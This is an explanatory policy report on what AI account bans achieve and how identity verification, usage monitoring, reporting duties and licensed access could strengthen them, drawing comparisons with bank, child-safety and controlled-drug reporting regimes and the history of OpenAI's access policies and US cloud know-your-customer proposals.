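# Enforcement against AI misuse after an account ban: identity checks, monitoring, reporting and licensed access to frontier models

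## What an account ban does and what it leaves undone

An account ban ends a person's access to a company's AI models. The company usually also bans any other accounts it can link to that person. Companies ban people for breaking their rules, such as by drafting phishing emails with a chatbot or asking a coding model to help break into a network, and no court or regulator takes part. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is more than sixteen times the 690,000 reported for the same months of 2025 in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

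Those totals include accounts banned for any violation of the terms of service, such as signing up from a country Anthropic does not serve, and Anthropic does not break them down by reason. They also count accounts, and one person can hold many. How much protection a ban gives depends on what the banned person can do next, which depends on how people get access to these models.

### Routes to a frontier model

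A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Most people use one through a chat account on a website or app such as ChatGPT or Claude. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it, can close the account.

Software developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests and receive answers. The provider can revoke an API customer's access as easily as it closes a chat account. But one customer may have built a product with thousands of users who never dealt with the provider, and a ban cuts off all of them unless the customer can identify who was responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that its warnings to API customers also work at the account level, based on the amount of violating activity across the customer's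 entire account.

Many businesses get their models from a cloud platform instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the addition of what was then OpenAI's most capable model. AWS handles enforcement on Bedrock. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores the prompts and answers retained for abuse checks, does not share them with the model's developer, and can suspend a customer's access to one model or to the whole service. If OpenAI bans someone from ChatGPT, any AWS account that person has stays open until AWS acts.

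Resellers sell access to a provider's model, with or without the provider's permission. Their customers do not need accounts with the provider, so the provider can close only the reseller's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one unauthorised network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

The last route requires no account. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, and run it on their own machine or on rented computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall these files after release and that malicious users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a closed model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a catalogue of possible controls on AI use, observes that there is no common system for monitoring people who run such models privately on their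 own computers. These models are only slightly weaker than the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A provider has full control over its own chat accounts and API. When its model is offered on a cloud platform, it relies on the platform to enforce a ban there. It has to keep searching for new accounts opened by resellers, and it has no control over an open-weight model once the files are released.

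### What a ban consists of

Providers also have milder sanctions than a ban. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them, or terminate their accounts. OpenAI similarly uses warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and for some violations gives the user a chance to correct the problem first. Anthropic's real-time safeguards also block some outputs, but a block is not a sanction and does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

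According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company aims to revoke access immediately for offences that warrant a ban, once automated systems have flagged the account and trained staff have reviewed it. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. The user can appeal.

The hard part is stopping a banned user from opening new accounts, because the provider has only indirect clues for recognising someone who is trying to look like a new customer. In the campaigns that Anthropic investigated, these included shared payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised requests from different accounts. A careful person acting alone leaves fewer clues. The shooter who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 had evaded a ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had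 named the shooter, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

Bans also fall on people who have done nothing wrong, and it is hard to tell how often. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. A year earlier the ratio was about one in 35. The reversals come to less than half of one percent of all 11.4 million bans, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate, because someone with a stock of throwaway accounts has no reason to appeal and an honest user may give up.

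A ban can be severe for customers who have built their work around one account, and it does the least harm to people who planned to lose theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that all 60 employees of a firm called Belo lost access at once. The notice did not say which rule the firm had broken, and the firm could respond only through an online form. Anthropic does let banned individuals log in to delete their account and, with some restrictions, export their data.

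### What remains undone

Banning an account does not identify the person who used it. The provider still has only the details it had before, which may be a name and a payment card or just an email address, and any of these could be fake.

Closing an account also does not alert potential victims. If the user was searching for weaknesses in a hospital's network, the hospital remains just as exposed, and it learns of the danger only if the provider separately decides to warn it. Other providers also have to be told, and any of them may otherwise accept the banned person as a new customer. Anthropic did share technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities when it found rivals copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on Claude's answers. That was a separate step from closing accounts, taken in a case where Anthropic's own commercial interests were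 at stake.

Police usually don't hear about a ban. OpenAI states that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, happen directly between the company and the user. A ban is also hardly a punishment in the ordinary sense, since the person loses a subscription and perhaps some saved work but pays no fine and gets no criminal record.

### Four further tools

Identity verification ties an account to a real person or a registered organisation, usually through an identity document and a selfie, or through business records. Banks have long done this under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer intends, before or while serving them. AI providers do some of this. OpenAI may disable an account if its holder does not complete a required identity or age check, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages also cover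 identity verification. Ansari distinguishes full KYC from the ordinary account authentication that all the large providers have. Under a stricter check, a banned person needs somebody else's identity to come back. However, honest users have to hand over sensitive documents, and those who have none may lose access.

Usage monitoring is the automated and human review of what users send to a model and what they get back. Classifiers, programs that score a conversation or an account for signs of a given kind of misuse, do much of this review. Better monitoring gets abusers banned sooner. It depends on data retention, the period for which a provider keeps prompts and outputs. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither after answering, so a reviewer cannot read them later. The obvious objection to monitoring is privacy. Ansari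 argues that a system in which regulators monitored individual queries would be legally closer to the surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

Reporting takes two forms. In a police referral, a provider tells law enforcement about a particular user on its own initiative, which can lead officers to a suspect. An incident report goes to a regulator and describes an event involving the model. It need not name anyone, and it mostly helps the regulator understand what is going wrong. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, so its staff have to judge from text how dangerous a stranger is. They risk missing an attack if they set the threshold too high, or sending police to someone who is only writing fiction if they set it too low.

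Tiered and licensed access limit what an ordinary account can do. Under tiered access, verified users get capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else. Providers do this because some requests are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful ends. A security engineer and a criminal may both want to know whether a software flaw can be exploited. In August 2026, for example, Amazon (2026) began offering two specialised OpenAI cybersecurity models on Bedrock to eligible customers only. An access licence goes further by requiring government permission before a given person or class of people may use a model. Under either system, someone who loses approval cannot regain the same capabilities by registering a new email address. But whoever grants approval also gains power over which firms may use the best tools, and small companies may find it harder to apply than large ones.

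### Police, courts and corrections as a yardstick

States have dealt with rule-breakers for much longer than AI companies have, and they divide the work. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance describes a sequence that runs from a case's entry into the system through prosecution, adjudication and sentencing to corrections. Three functions matter for comparison with a ban. Police find out who did what and collect evidence, with legal powers to search and arrest. Courts decide whether the accused is guilty and set the sanction. Corrections (prisons, probation and parole) carries out the sanction and ends it.

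An AI provider's own staff detect the violation, decide that it happened, impose the penalty and hear the appeal. They cannot search a house or compel a witness, and a permanent account closure has no end date. Criminal procedure keeps these roles apart to protect the individual. The Bureau of Justice Statistics explains that US courts require specific steps to prevent "undue intervention from the State."

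A provider has some advantages over the state. It can act within minutes and without a trial, and it sees conduct that no police force would otherwise learn about. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the justice system does not respond to most crime, because so much of it goes undiscovered or unreported.

### A simple model of when abuse pays

A small calculation shows how these measures interact. It is illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that an abuser gains *v* dollars a day from misusing a model and that an account lasts *T* days before the provider closes it. A replacement costs *c*, which covers the fee, any false documents and the abuser's time. With probability *q* per account, the abuser also suffers a penalty *P*, such as a fine. Abuse then pays for as long as

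*vT* > *c* + *qP*.

In the base case, *v* is $50, *T* is ten days, *c* is $20 and there is no penalty. The table gives the results for this case and four variations.

| Situation | Gain (*vT*) | Replacement (*c*) | Expected penalty (*qP*) | Net per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only | $500 | $20 | $0 | $480 |
| Replacement costs $200 | $500 | $200 | $0 | $300 |
| Account lasts 3 days | $150 | $20 | $0 | $130 |
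| Both changes together | $150 | $200 | $0 | −$50 |
| Ban only, plus a 1% chance of a $50,000 penalty | $500 | $20 | $500 | −$20 |

More expensive accounts and faster detection together turn the abuser's profit into a loss, though neither is enough alone. Dividing *c* by *v* gives the time the provider has to catch the abuser before the account has paid for itself. Identity checks that raise the price of a replacement account from $20 to $200 extend that time from less than ten hours to four days, which is a far more realistic target for a team of human reviewers.

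Replacing a banned account can cost very little. The University of Cambridge runs an index of the cost of getting a fake account past text-message verification on more than 500 platforms, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the throwaway phone numbers typically sell for under 30 US cents. That research covers social media and commercial sites in general, and a paid AI account costs more than a phone number. But the security company Okta has found resellers offering AI access at 70 to 90 percent below the subscription price.

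By contrast, even a small chance of the penalty is enough to deter if the sum is large. But even a 1 percent chance is hard to achieve, because the provider must identify the person and report them, police must take up the case, and a court must convict. If each of those four steps succeeds one time in three, the combined chance is just over 1 percent. An abuser who gets through 36 accounts in a year, however, takes that 1 percent risk 36 times and has about a 30 percent chance of being convicted at least once.

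The formula assumes that the abuser earns a continuing income from the model and has no better alternative. If an open-weight model would earn the abuser $45 of the $50 a day, a strict provider mostly drives the abuser to the open-weight model, and the harm continues. The formula also omits honest customers, who bear much of any increase in *c*.

Account bans raise the price of abuse, which deters people who care about the cost. This fails altogether against a person planning one attack, who needs a single account for as long as the preparation takes. The price of the next account is irrelevant to that person, and a ban that comes after the attack prevents nothing. It also fails against anyone indifferent to cost, such as a state intelligence service or an attacker who does not expect to survive. Ansari rated twenty controls on AI use against users of differing means and judged thirteen adequate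 against a user with few resources, but only three against one with the resources of a state. These ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than test results, but they are consistent with this limit on what higher prices can deter.

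## How banks, online platforms and drug suppliers screen and report customers

Closing an account is a weak deterrent unless someone also identifies the abuser and tells the authorities. US law has required some private businesses to do this for decades, and many proposals for controlling access to AI borrow from these rules. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Online platforms must report the child sexual abuse material they come across. Drug suppliers may sell opioids and similar drugs only to registered buyers, and must report unusual orders. Businesses file millions of these reports a year, but it is much less clear how many help catch criminals.

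### Banks

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to keep records and to report certain transactions to the government. A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. Since 1996 banks have also filed suspicious activity reports (SARs), which call for judgement. A bank must file one on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the Act's rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, a bank must also collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number before opening an account, and then verify the customer's identity.

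Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four consecutive days, using a different branch each time. Each deposit is just below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and splitting up deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime. A clerk notices and tells the bank's compliance department, where an analyst compares the deposits with the account's history and with what the owner has said about the café's takings. If the pattern still looks suspicious, the bank generally has 30 days to send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank must not tell the owner about the report, and the owner cannot sue the bank for making it.

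FinCEN puts the suspicious activity report (SAR) in a database that investigators can search. A tax investigator who looks up the café owner months later may find it. The SAR is only a lead, so the investigator still has to obtain the underlying bank records, and a prosecutor has to prove the case in court. Filing a SAR does not freeze any money, and the bank decides for itself whether to keep the account open.

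Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Some 464 agencies can search the database of these reports directly. The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, consulted it in 94 percent of its cases. In 88.6 percent of the cases the branch opened that year, the database held at least one report on the main subject, but only 11.7 percent of its investigations started from a report. The reports seem to help the IRS much more often with people it is already investigating than with finding new suspects.

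The share of reports that anyone uses is harder to establish. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes, covering areas from financial crime to terrorism, show about 20,000 SARs that named a subject of an FBI investigation. That is roughly 0.4 percent of the SARs filed that year, but the figure excludes every other agency, and a report can become useful years after the bank files it. The evidence is better for currency transaction reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement had accessed about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 through 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

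Banks get little help in writing better reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) points out that law enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell the banks. Many police forces also cannot search the database of reports directly. According to GAO figures cited in American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, more than 85 percent of federal agencies had direct access, but only 54 percent of state agencies and 1 percent of local ones did.

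Compliance costs are proportionally highest for small banks. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks and estimated direct costs at about 2 percent of operating expenses for each of the three smallest, compared with less than 1 percent for each of the three largest.

Whether the effort is worth the money is disputed. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, argued in the journal *Policy Design and Practice* in 2020 that it is close to useless. By Pol's estimate, authorities worldwide recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar recovered. But estimates of criminal income are very rough, and money recovered is a narrow measure of success. It misses criminals who never tried to use a bank, as well as convictions for other crimes that rested partly on bank records.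 Still, defenders of the rules cannot easily show how much crime the rules deter, and the benefits would have to be very large to make up the difference between spending and recoveries that Pol estimates.

Reporting works better when it is fast and someone is ready to act on it. FinCEN runs a programme for victims of online fraud that quickly contacts FinCEN's foreign counterparts to stop stolen payments. In fiscal 2025, victims reported losses of $363 million to the programme, and FinCEN's partners froze half of that.

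Banks can also legally warn each other about suspected money launderers and terrorists. More than 7,200 institutions had signed up to do so by 2025, though only about 1.4 percent of that year's suspicious activity reports mentioned information shared this way. Police can also ask banks about suspects through FinCEN. In fiscal 2025 they sent 1,065 requests naming 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses. A suspect who loses an account at one bank can therefore still be identified at another.

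The rules also give banks a reason to drop or refuse whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer shops or charities working in war zones, without judging each customer separately. This is called "de-risking". Suppose a money-transfer shop earns a bank $2,000 a year, but checking its transactions costs $5,000. The bank loses money on the shop even if the owner is honest. If the owner is dishonest, the bank may also be fined, while turning away an honest owner rarely costs it anything. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025.

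Banks routinely file SARs on cannabis businesses, which many states allow but federal law has long prohibited. About 80 percent of these reports note only that the customer is in the cannabis trade, and about 13 percent record that the bank has ended the relationship, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). A reporting rule can thus fill a database with entries that nobody considers suspicious. The percentages are shares of reports, not of businesses, so they do not show how many firms lost their accounts.

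### Online platforms and child sexual abuse material

Online platforms in the U.S. have a narrower duty. Under *Reporting requirements of providers* (18 U.S.C. 2258A), a company that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent child sexual abuse offence on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible. The report goes to the CyberTipline, a clearing house run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by the government. A large platform that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000, or up to $1 million for a repeat offence. AI companies, including OpenAI, also file these reports.

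The same statute does not require companies to monitor their users or scan for abuse material, although many do so voluntarily. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) explains why Congress left this out. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but generally leaves private companies free to search their own services. If Congress ordered platforms to search, courts could treat them as agents of the government, whose searches normally need a warrant. Judges might then throw out the evidence, making offenders harder to convict.

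In a typical case, a user uploads an image and the platform's software matches it to a known abuse image. The company closes the account and sends NCMEC a report, which may include the image, an email address and an internet address. The statute lets the company decide what to include. NCMEC uses the report to work out where the user is, then passes US cases to federal agencies or one of 61 regional task forces, and foreign cases to police abroad. An officer then has to find out who was using the internet address, which can take several subpoenas. If nobody at the platform opened the file before sending it, many officers get a warrant before looking at the image, because some courts require one. Police may then search the suspect's home and spend months examining the suspect's devices.

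NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. About 77 percent concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people who work with these reports, including police, prosecutors and platform staff. They give two rough estimates of how many reports to the US task forces lead to an arrest, 5 percent from testimony to Congress and 7.6 percent from one police officer. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8 percent of the reports there had led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a victim of sexual blackmail. Several interviewees still thought the system extremely valuable as it was, and sending a report takes a platform very little effort.

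A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about eight every working day. Grossman and colleagues conclude that sorting the reports is a more fundamental problem than their volume, because two reports can look almost identical when only one leads investigators to a child in danger. One report about a single uploaded image led to five arrests, including the arrest of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Many task forces no longer have time to investigate reports like that one.

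The law makes sorting reports harder because it sets heavy fines for failing to report but no penalty for sending a useless report. An employee at one platform told the researchers that over-reporting seemed the safest policy. Officers complained about incomplete forms and old images that people had shared as jokes or in outrage. NCMEC and the police are also wary of telling platforms how to write better reports, because a court might decide that detailed instructions had made the platforms government agents.

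AI companies have also sent many reports that police cannot use. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding possible abuse images in training data, and none of them contained anything that police could act on. Another 133,000 contained too little information to show how AI was involved. Most reports from several companies, including Amazon's AI division, xAI and Character Technologies, also failed to show where the offence took place, though NCMEC says that Amazon and xAI improved markedly in early 2026. If AI companies start to report more kinds of misuse, their first reports will probably have similar gaps.

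Changes in the law can alter reporting quickly. In May 2024 Congress extended platforms' duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). This twelvefold rise is weak evidence that trafficking itself increased. Congress also made companies keep the reported material for a year, up from 90 days, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code. Officers had complained that by the time they reached a report, the platform had often deleted the data they needed.

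### Suppliers of controlled drugs

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 is the closest parallel to a licensing system for powerful AI models. Under the Act, businesses and practitioners must register before they can handle drugs with a potential for abuse, including opioid painkillers. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) describes a "closed system" in which a registered party accounts for the drug at every step from the factory to the patient. Patients do not register, but they need a prescription from a registered practitioner.

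A doctor applies to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), pays $888 and, if approved, gets a registration that lasts three years. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026), a DEA specialist verifies the applicant's state medical licence, address and Social Security number, and runs a background check. Anything worrying should go to an investigator.

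These checks seem to keep out most people who lack the basic qualification. Of the 300 registered practitioners the auditors checked, 297 had an active state licence. But eight had arrests or periods of probation on their state records, and DEA staff had referred only two of them for further review. The DEA's computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals between 2022 and 2024 without human review. The agency has fewer than 700 investigators for more than 1.9 million practitioners, so it does no routine inspections of them and mostly waits for complaints.

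Manufacturers and distributors must also run a system for spotting suspicious orders and report those orders to the DEA. According to the agency's training slides, *ARCOS and SORS Virtual Training* (2025), the legal definition includes orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. A distributor that normally sends a small-town pharmacy 5,000 oxycodone pills a month should therefore report a sudden order for 50,000.

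This safeguard largely failed during the opioid epidemic. Opioid overdoses killed 47,600 people in the United States in 2017, though illegal heroin and fentanyl caused many of those deaths. The DEA had set up a database for suspicious order reports in 2008. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report, but the database held reports from only eight of them, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Most of the others had sent their reports to the DEA's regional offices, which never uploaded them. When the Inspector General's office asked for those reports, the DEA could not find them.

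The agency also made little use of its other powers. It can suspend a registration immediately, before any hearing, but from 2013 it rarely did. The DEA also decides how much of each drug manufacturers may produce, and its 2013 limit for oxycodone was more than four times the 2002 limit. This points to a weakness in the legal definition too, because when orders are rising everywhere, a pharmacy whose orders rise just as fast does not depart from the normal pattern.

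Each distributor could see only its own sales, so a pharmacy that split its purchases among five suppliers could look ordinary to every one of them. In 2018 the DEA introduced a tool that shows a supplier how many other companies have sold to a customer in the past six months, and how much. Congress ordered a central database of suspicious orders that same year, but in 2020 GAO found that the DEA was still doing too little analysis of its data to find suspicious buyers on its own initiative. AI providers also see only their own part of the activity when an abuser spreads work across several models, and they had no similar shared record.

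A doctor or company registered with the DEA gets a more formal process than a bank customer or a ChatGPT user. The DEA normally has to give its reasons for revoking a registration and offer a hearing. It publishes its final decisions, and was still adding ones on individual practitioners to its public list in December 2026. Someone who has lost a registration can apply again, but will usually have to accept responsibility and show that the problem won't recur. This process is slower than closing an account, which a bank or an AI company can do the same day. The Inspector General reported in 2019 that the DEA was struggling to reach final decisions on time.

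### What AI providers lacked

The three systems divide up the work differently:

| | Banks | Online platforms | Drug suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Bank staff and software | Platform staff and software, by choice | The DEA at registration, suppliers at each order |
| Who receives reports | FinCEN | NCMEC | The DEA |
| Who investigates | Federal, state and local agencies | Regional task forces and police abroad | The DEA |
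| Who decides on exclusion | The bank | The platform | The DEA, usually after offering a hearing |
| How exclusion ends | A bank accepts the customer | The platform reverses the ban | The DEA approves a new application |
| Who supervises | FinCEN and bank regulators | The Attorney General, for failures to report | The DEA |

When AI companies began banning people for fraud, hacking or planning violence, most of these arrangements had no equivalent in their industry. No law defined what should make a provider suspicious. OpenAI had set its own threshold for going to the police, and another provider could choose a different one. There was also no single body to receive reports. A provider had to work out which police force to call, and if three companies each noticed part of the same person's plan, nobody was in a position to put the parts together. No supervisor inspected providers or fined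 them for failing to look for misuse or to report what they found. Child sexual abuse material was the main exception, because the existing duty to report it already covered AI companies.

Creating these institutions for AI would not guarantee that they work. Drug suppliers had a definition of what to report, an agency to report to and a supervisor throughout the opioid epidemic, and reports still went missing. Having staff to read the reports matters at least as much as requiring them to be filed, and it costs far more.

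Suspicion would also be harder to define for AI. Drug suppliers can count pills, and banks can compare deposits with a customer's usual income. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever has it. But a dual-use request can read the same from a legitimate user as from a malicious one, so a provider would need to know who is asking and what they are authorised to do.

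## Vetted access, licensing proposals and the cloud customer rule, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI once tried to find out who its users were and what they wanted to do before giving them access, but it abandoned that approach in 2022. In 2023 politicians, companies and researchers proposed that governments take over some of the checking, and in 2024 the US Commerce Department drafted a rule for cloud companies. Very little of this became law. Most of the proposals dealt with the people who build AI models and barely covered the people who use them.

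### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable English, but held back the full version. The company feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. This approach, called staged release, let anyone download each published version without checks. The delay only gave OpenAI time to look for problems before releasing the next one.

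The delay was short. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of the full GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, trained an equivalent model for $672.

OpenAI controlled the next model, GPT-3, much more tightly. From June 2020 it ran the model on its own servers and let developers send requests through an API. Developers had to join a waiting list, explain what they wanted to build, and get OpenAI's approval before opening a product to the public. In 2021 OpenAI cut off the game designer Jason Rohrer, whose chatbot could imitate dead people, after he refused to add the filters and monitoring it demanded. OpenAI reviewed only the developers, so people who chatted with their products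 did not have to apply.

OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, saying that better safeguards had made it unnecessary. A year later it stopped requiring developers to register their products and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. It gave little explanation for the second change, but one possible reason is that few people would admit on an application form to the kinds of misuse OpenAI had found. In a 2022 essay on the lessons of GPT-3, it wrote that it had prepared mainly for political disinformation but had also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

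Reviewing every product was also slow, and developers were beginning to have alternatives. The research group EleutherAI had published GPT-J, a smaller open-weight model, in June 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it gained a million users in five days, far too many to interview. By December 2026, OpenAI had not resumed general review of customers' plans, although it had started vetting people again for some cybersecurity work.

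### Licences for developers and licences for users

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued instead for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risks.

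Altman was describing a licence for developers, similar to the approval a car maker needs before selling a new model. A licence for users would be more like a driving licence. The difference matters after an account ban, because withdrawing a user's licence would shut one person out of every provider that checks licences, while withdrawing a developer's licence would force the company to stop training or selling its model and so affect all its customers.

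Microsoft's proposal came closer to covering users. *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, also from May 2023, called for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. It also proposed know-your-customer rules modelled on those in banking. For sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly with the customer, whether the model's developer, a cloud platform or a business selling an app, would have to know who that customer was. The proposal therefore covered several of the routes by which a banned person can return.

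Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the fullest academic case for licensing developers in July 2023. Their *Frontier AI Regulation* starts from three problems: developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, they cannot reliably prevent misuse once people have access to it, and its capabilities can spread through theft, copying or open release. If all three are true, a regulator that waits for harm may be too late to control the model. The paper proposes safety standards, registration of developers and some means of enforcement. Licensing is the strictest enforcement option it considers, and the paper treats it with some caution because a licence could also slow innovation and entrench large firms.

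In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a legislative framework that included a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it. President Biden took a milder step that October with an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By December 2026, the United States still had no general licensing system for AI developers, although new bills for a federal regulator were before Congress. An export directive in June 2026 raised the separate question of government permission to use a model.

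### Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud computing

A licensing agency would need a way to find the developers it was supposed to license. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed looking for them among the customers of cloud companies. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most developers rent. The cloud company already knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills by usage.

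The proposal also addressed a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, which they thought would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers. They saw renting as easier to control than selling, because a cloud company can limit or cut off a customer's computing power at any time, while a seller loses control of a chip once it is exported.

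Only customers above a threshold would face the full check. Egan and Heim measured it in the total number of calculations a customer runs, and suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which they said had cost an estimated $50 million. A rough example shows how a cloud company could apply this. Suppose that a customer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, and that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The total is

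10,000 × 5.2 million × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is close to outside estimates for GPT-4. At $3 an hour for each chip, the bill would be about $43 million. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which this customer would reach on days 30 and 48. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

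The check resembles the one a bank runs on a corporate client. The cloud company would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors, senior managers and "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control the business. It would check these details against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. It would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include appearing on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than the best current models need.

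Egan and Heim expected customers to try to evade the threshold, much as bank customers split up cash deposits. A developer could divide a project among several cloud companies or use shell companies. Cloud companies would have to share information to catch this, but US competition law might restrict that, so Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what the companies could share. They also mentioned a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

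A customer's stated purpose is harder to check. Cloud companies often promise not to look at what customers run, and some offer systems that make it technically impossible for them to look. Egan and Heim proposed relying on outward signs, such as the number of chips and how they are connected, which can help distinguish training a model from running one. The scheme would also have missed companies training on their own chips. Egan and Heim suggested that the government consider extending it to these companies, but left the details to later work.

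Nobody adopted the scheme as written. But the proposal had recommended building it on an existing executive order about cloud customers, and the Commerce Department was already working on a rule to carry out that order.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

President Trump had signed the order in January 2021, at the end of his first term. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could get the legal papers needed to identify them. AI providers have much the same problem with banned users. Allison and Triolo (2024) recount in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that early work on the rule stalled when industry objected. Biden's 2023 order then added a second task, reporting foreign customers who trained powerful AI models.

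The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, aimed the rule at US companies that rent out computing infrastructure on which customers can run their own software. Its identity checks had no threshold, unlike those in Egan and Heim's scheme, and would have covered even free trials.

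Under the proposal, an American cloud company renting a server to a software firm in Singapore would need a written "customer identification program". It would collect the firm's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and would have to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the firm or exercised substantial control over it. It could verify these details with documents or by other means, and would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. The program would have to specify when to refuse the account, allow restricted use or close the account if the company could not establish who the firm was.

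Cloud companies would not have to verify American customers, but they would first have to ask enough questions to determine who was American. The Bureau decided against collecting national identification numbers because it considered this too burdensome. Companies would have to certify their programs every year, list unverified foreign customers, and explain how they would stop people who had failed the check from opening new accounts.

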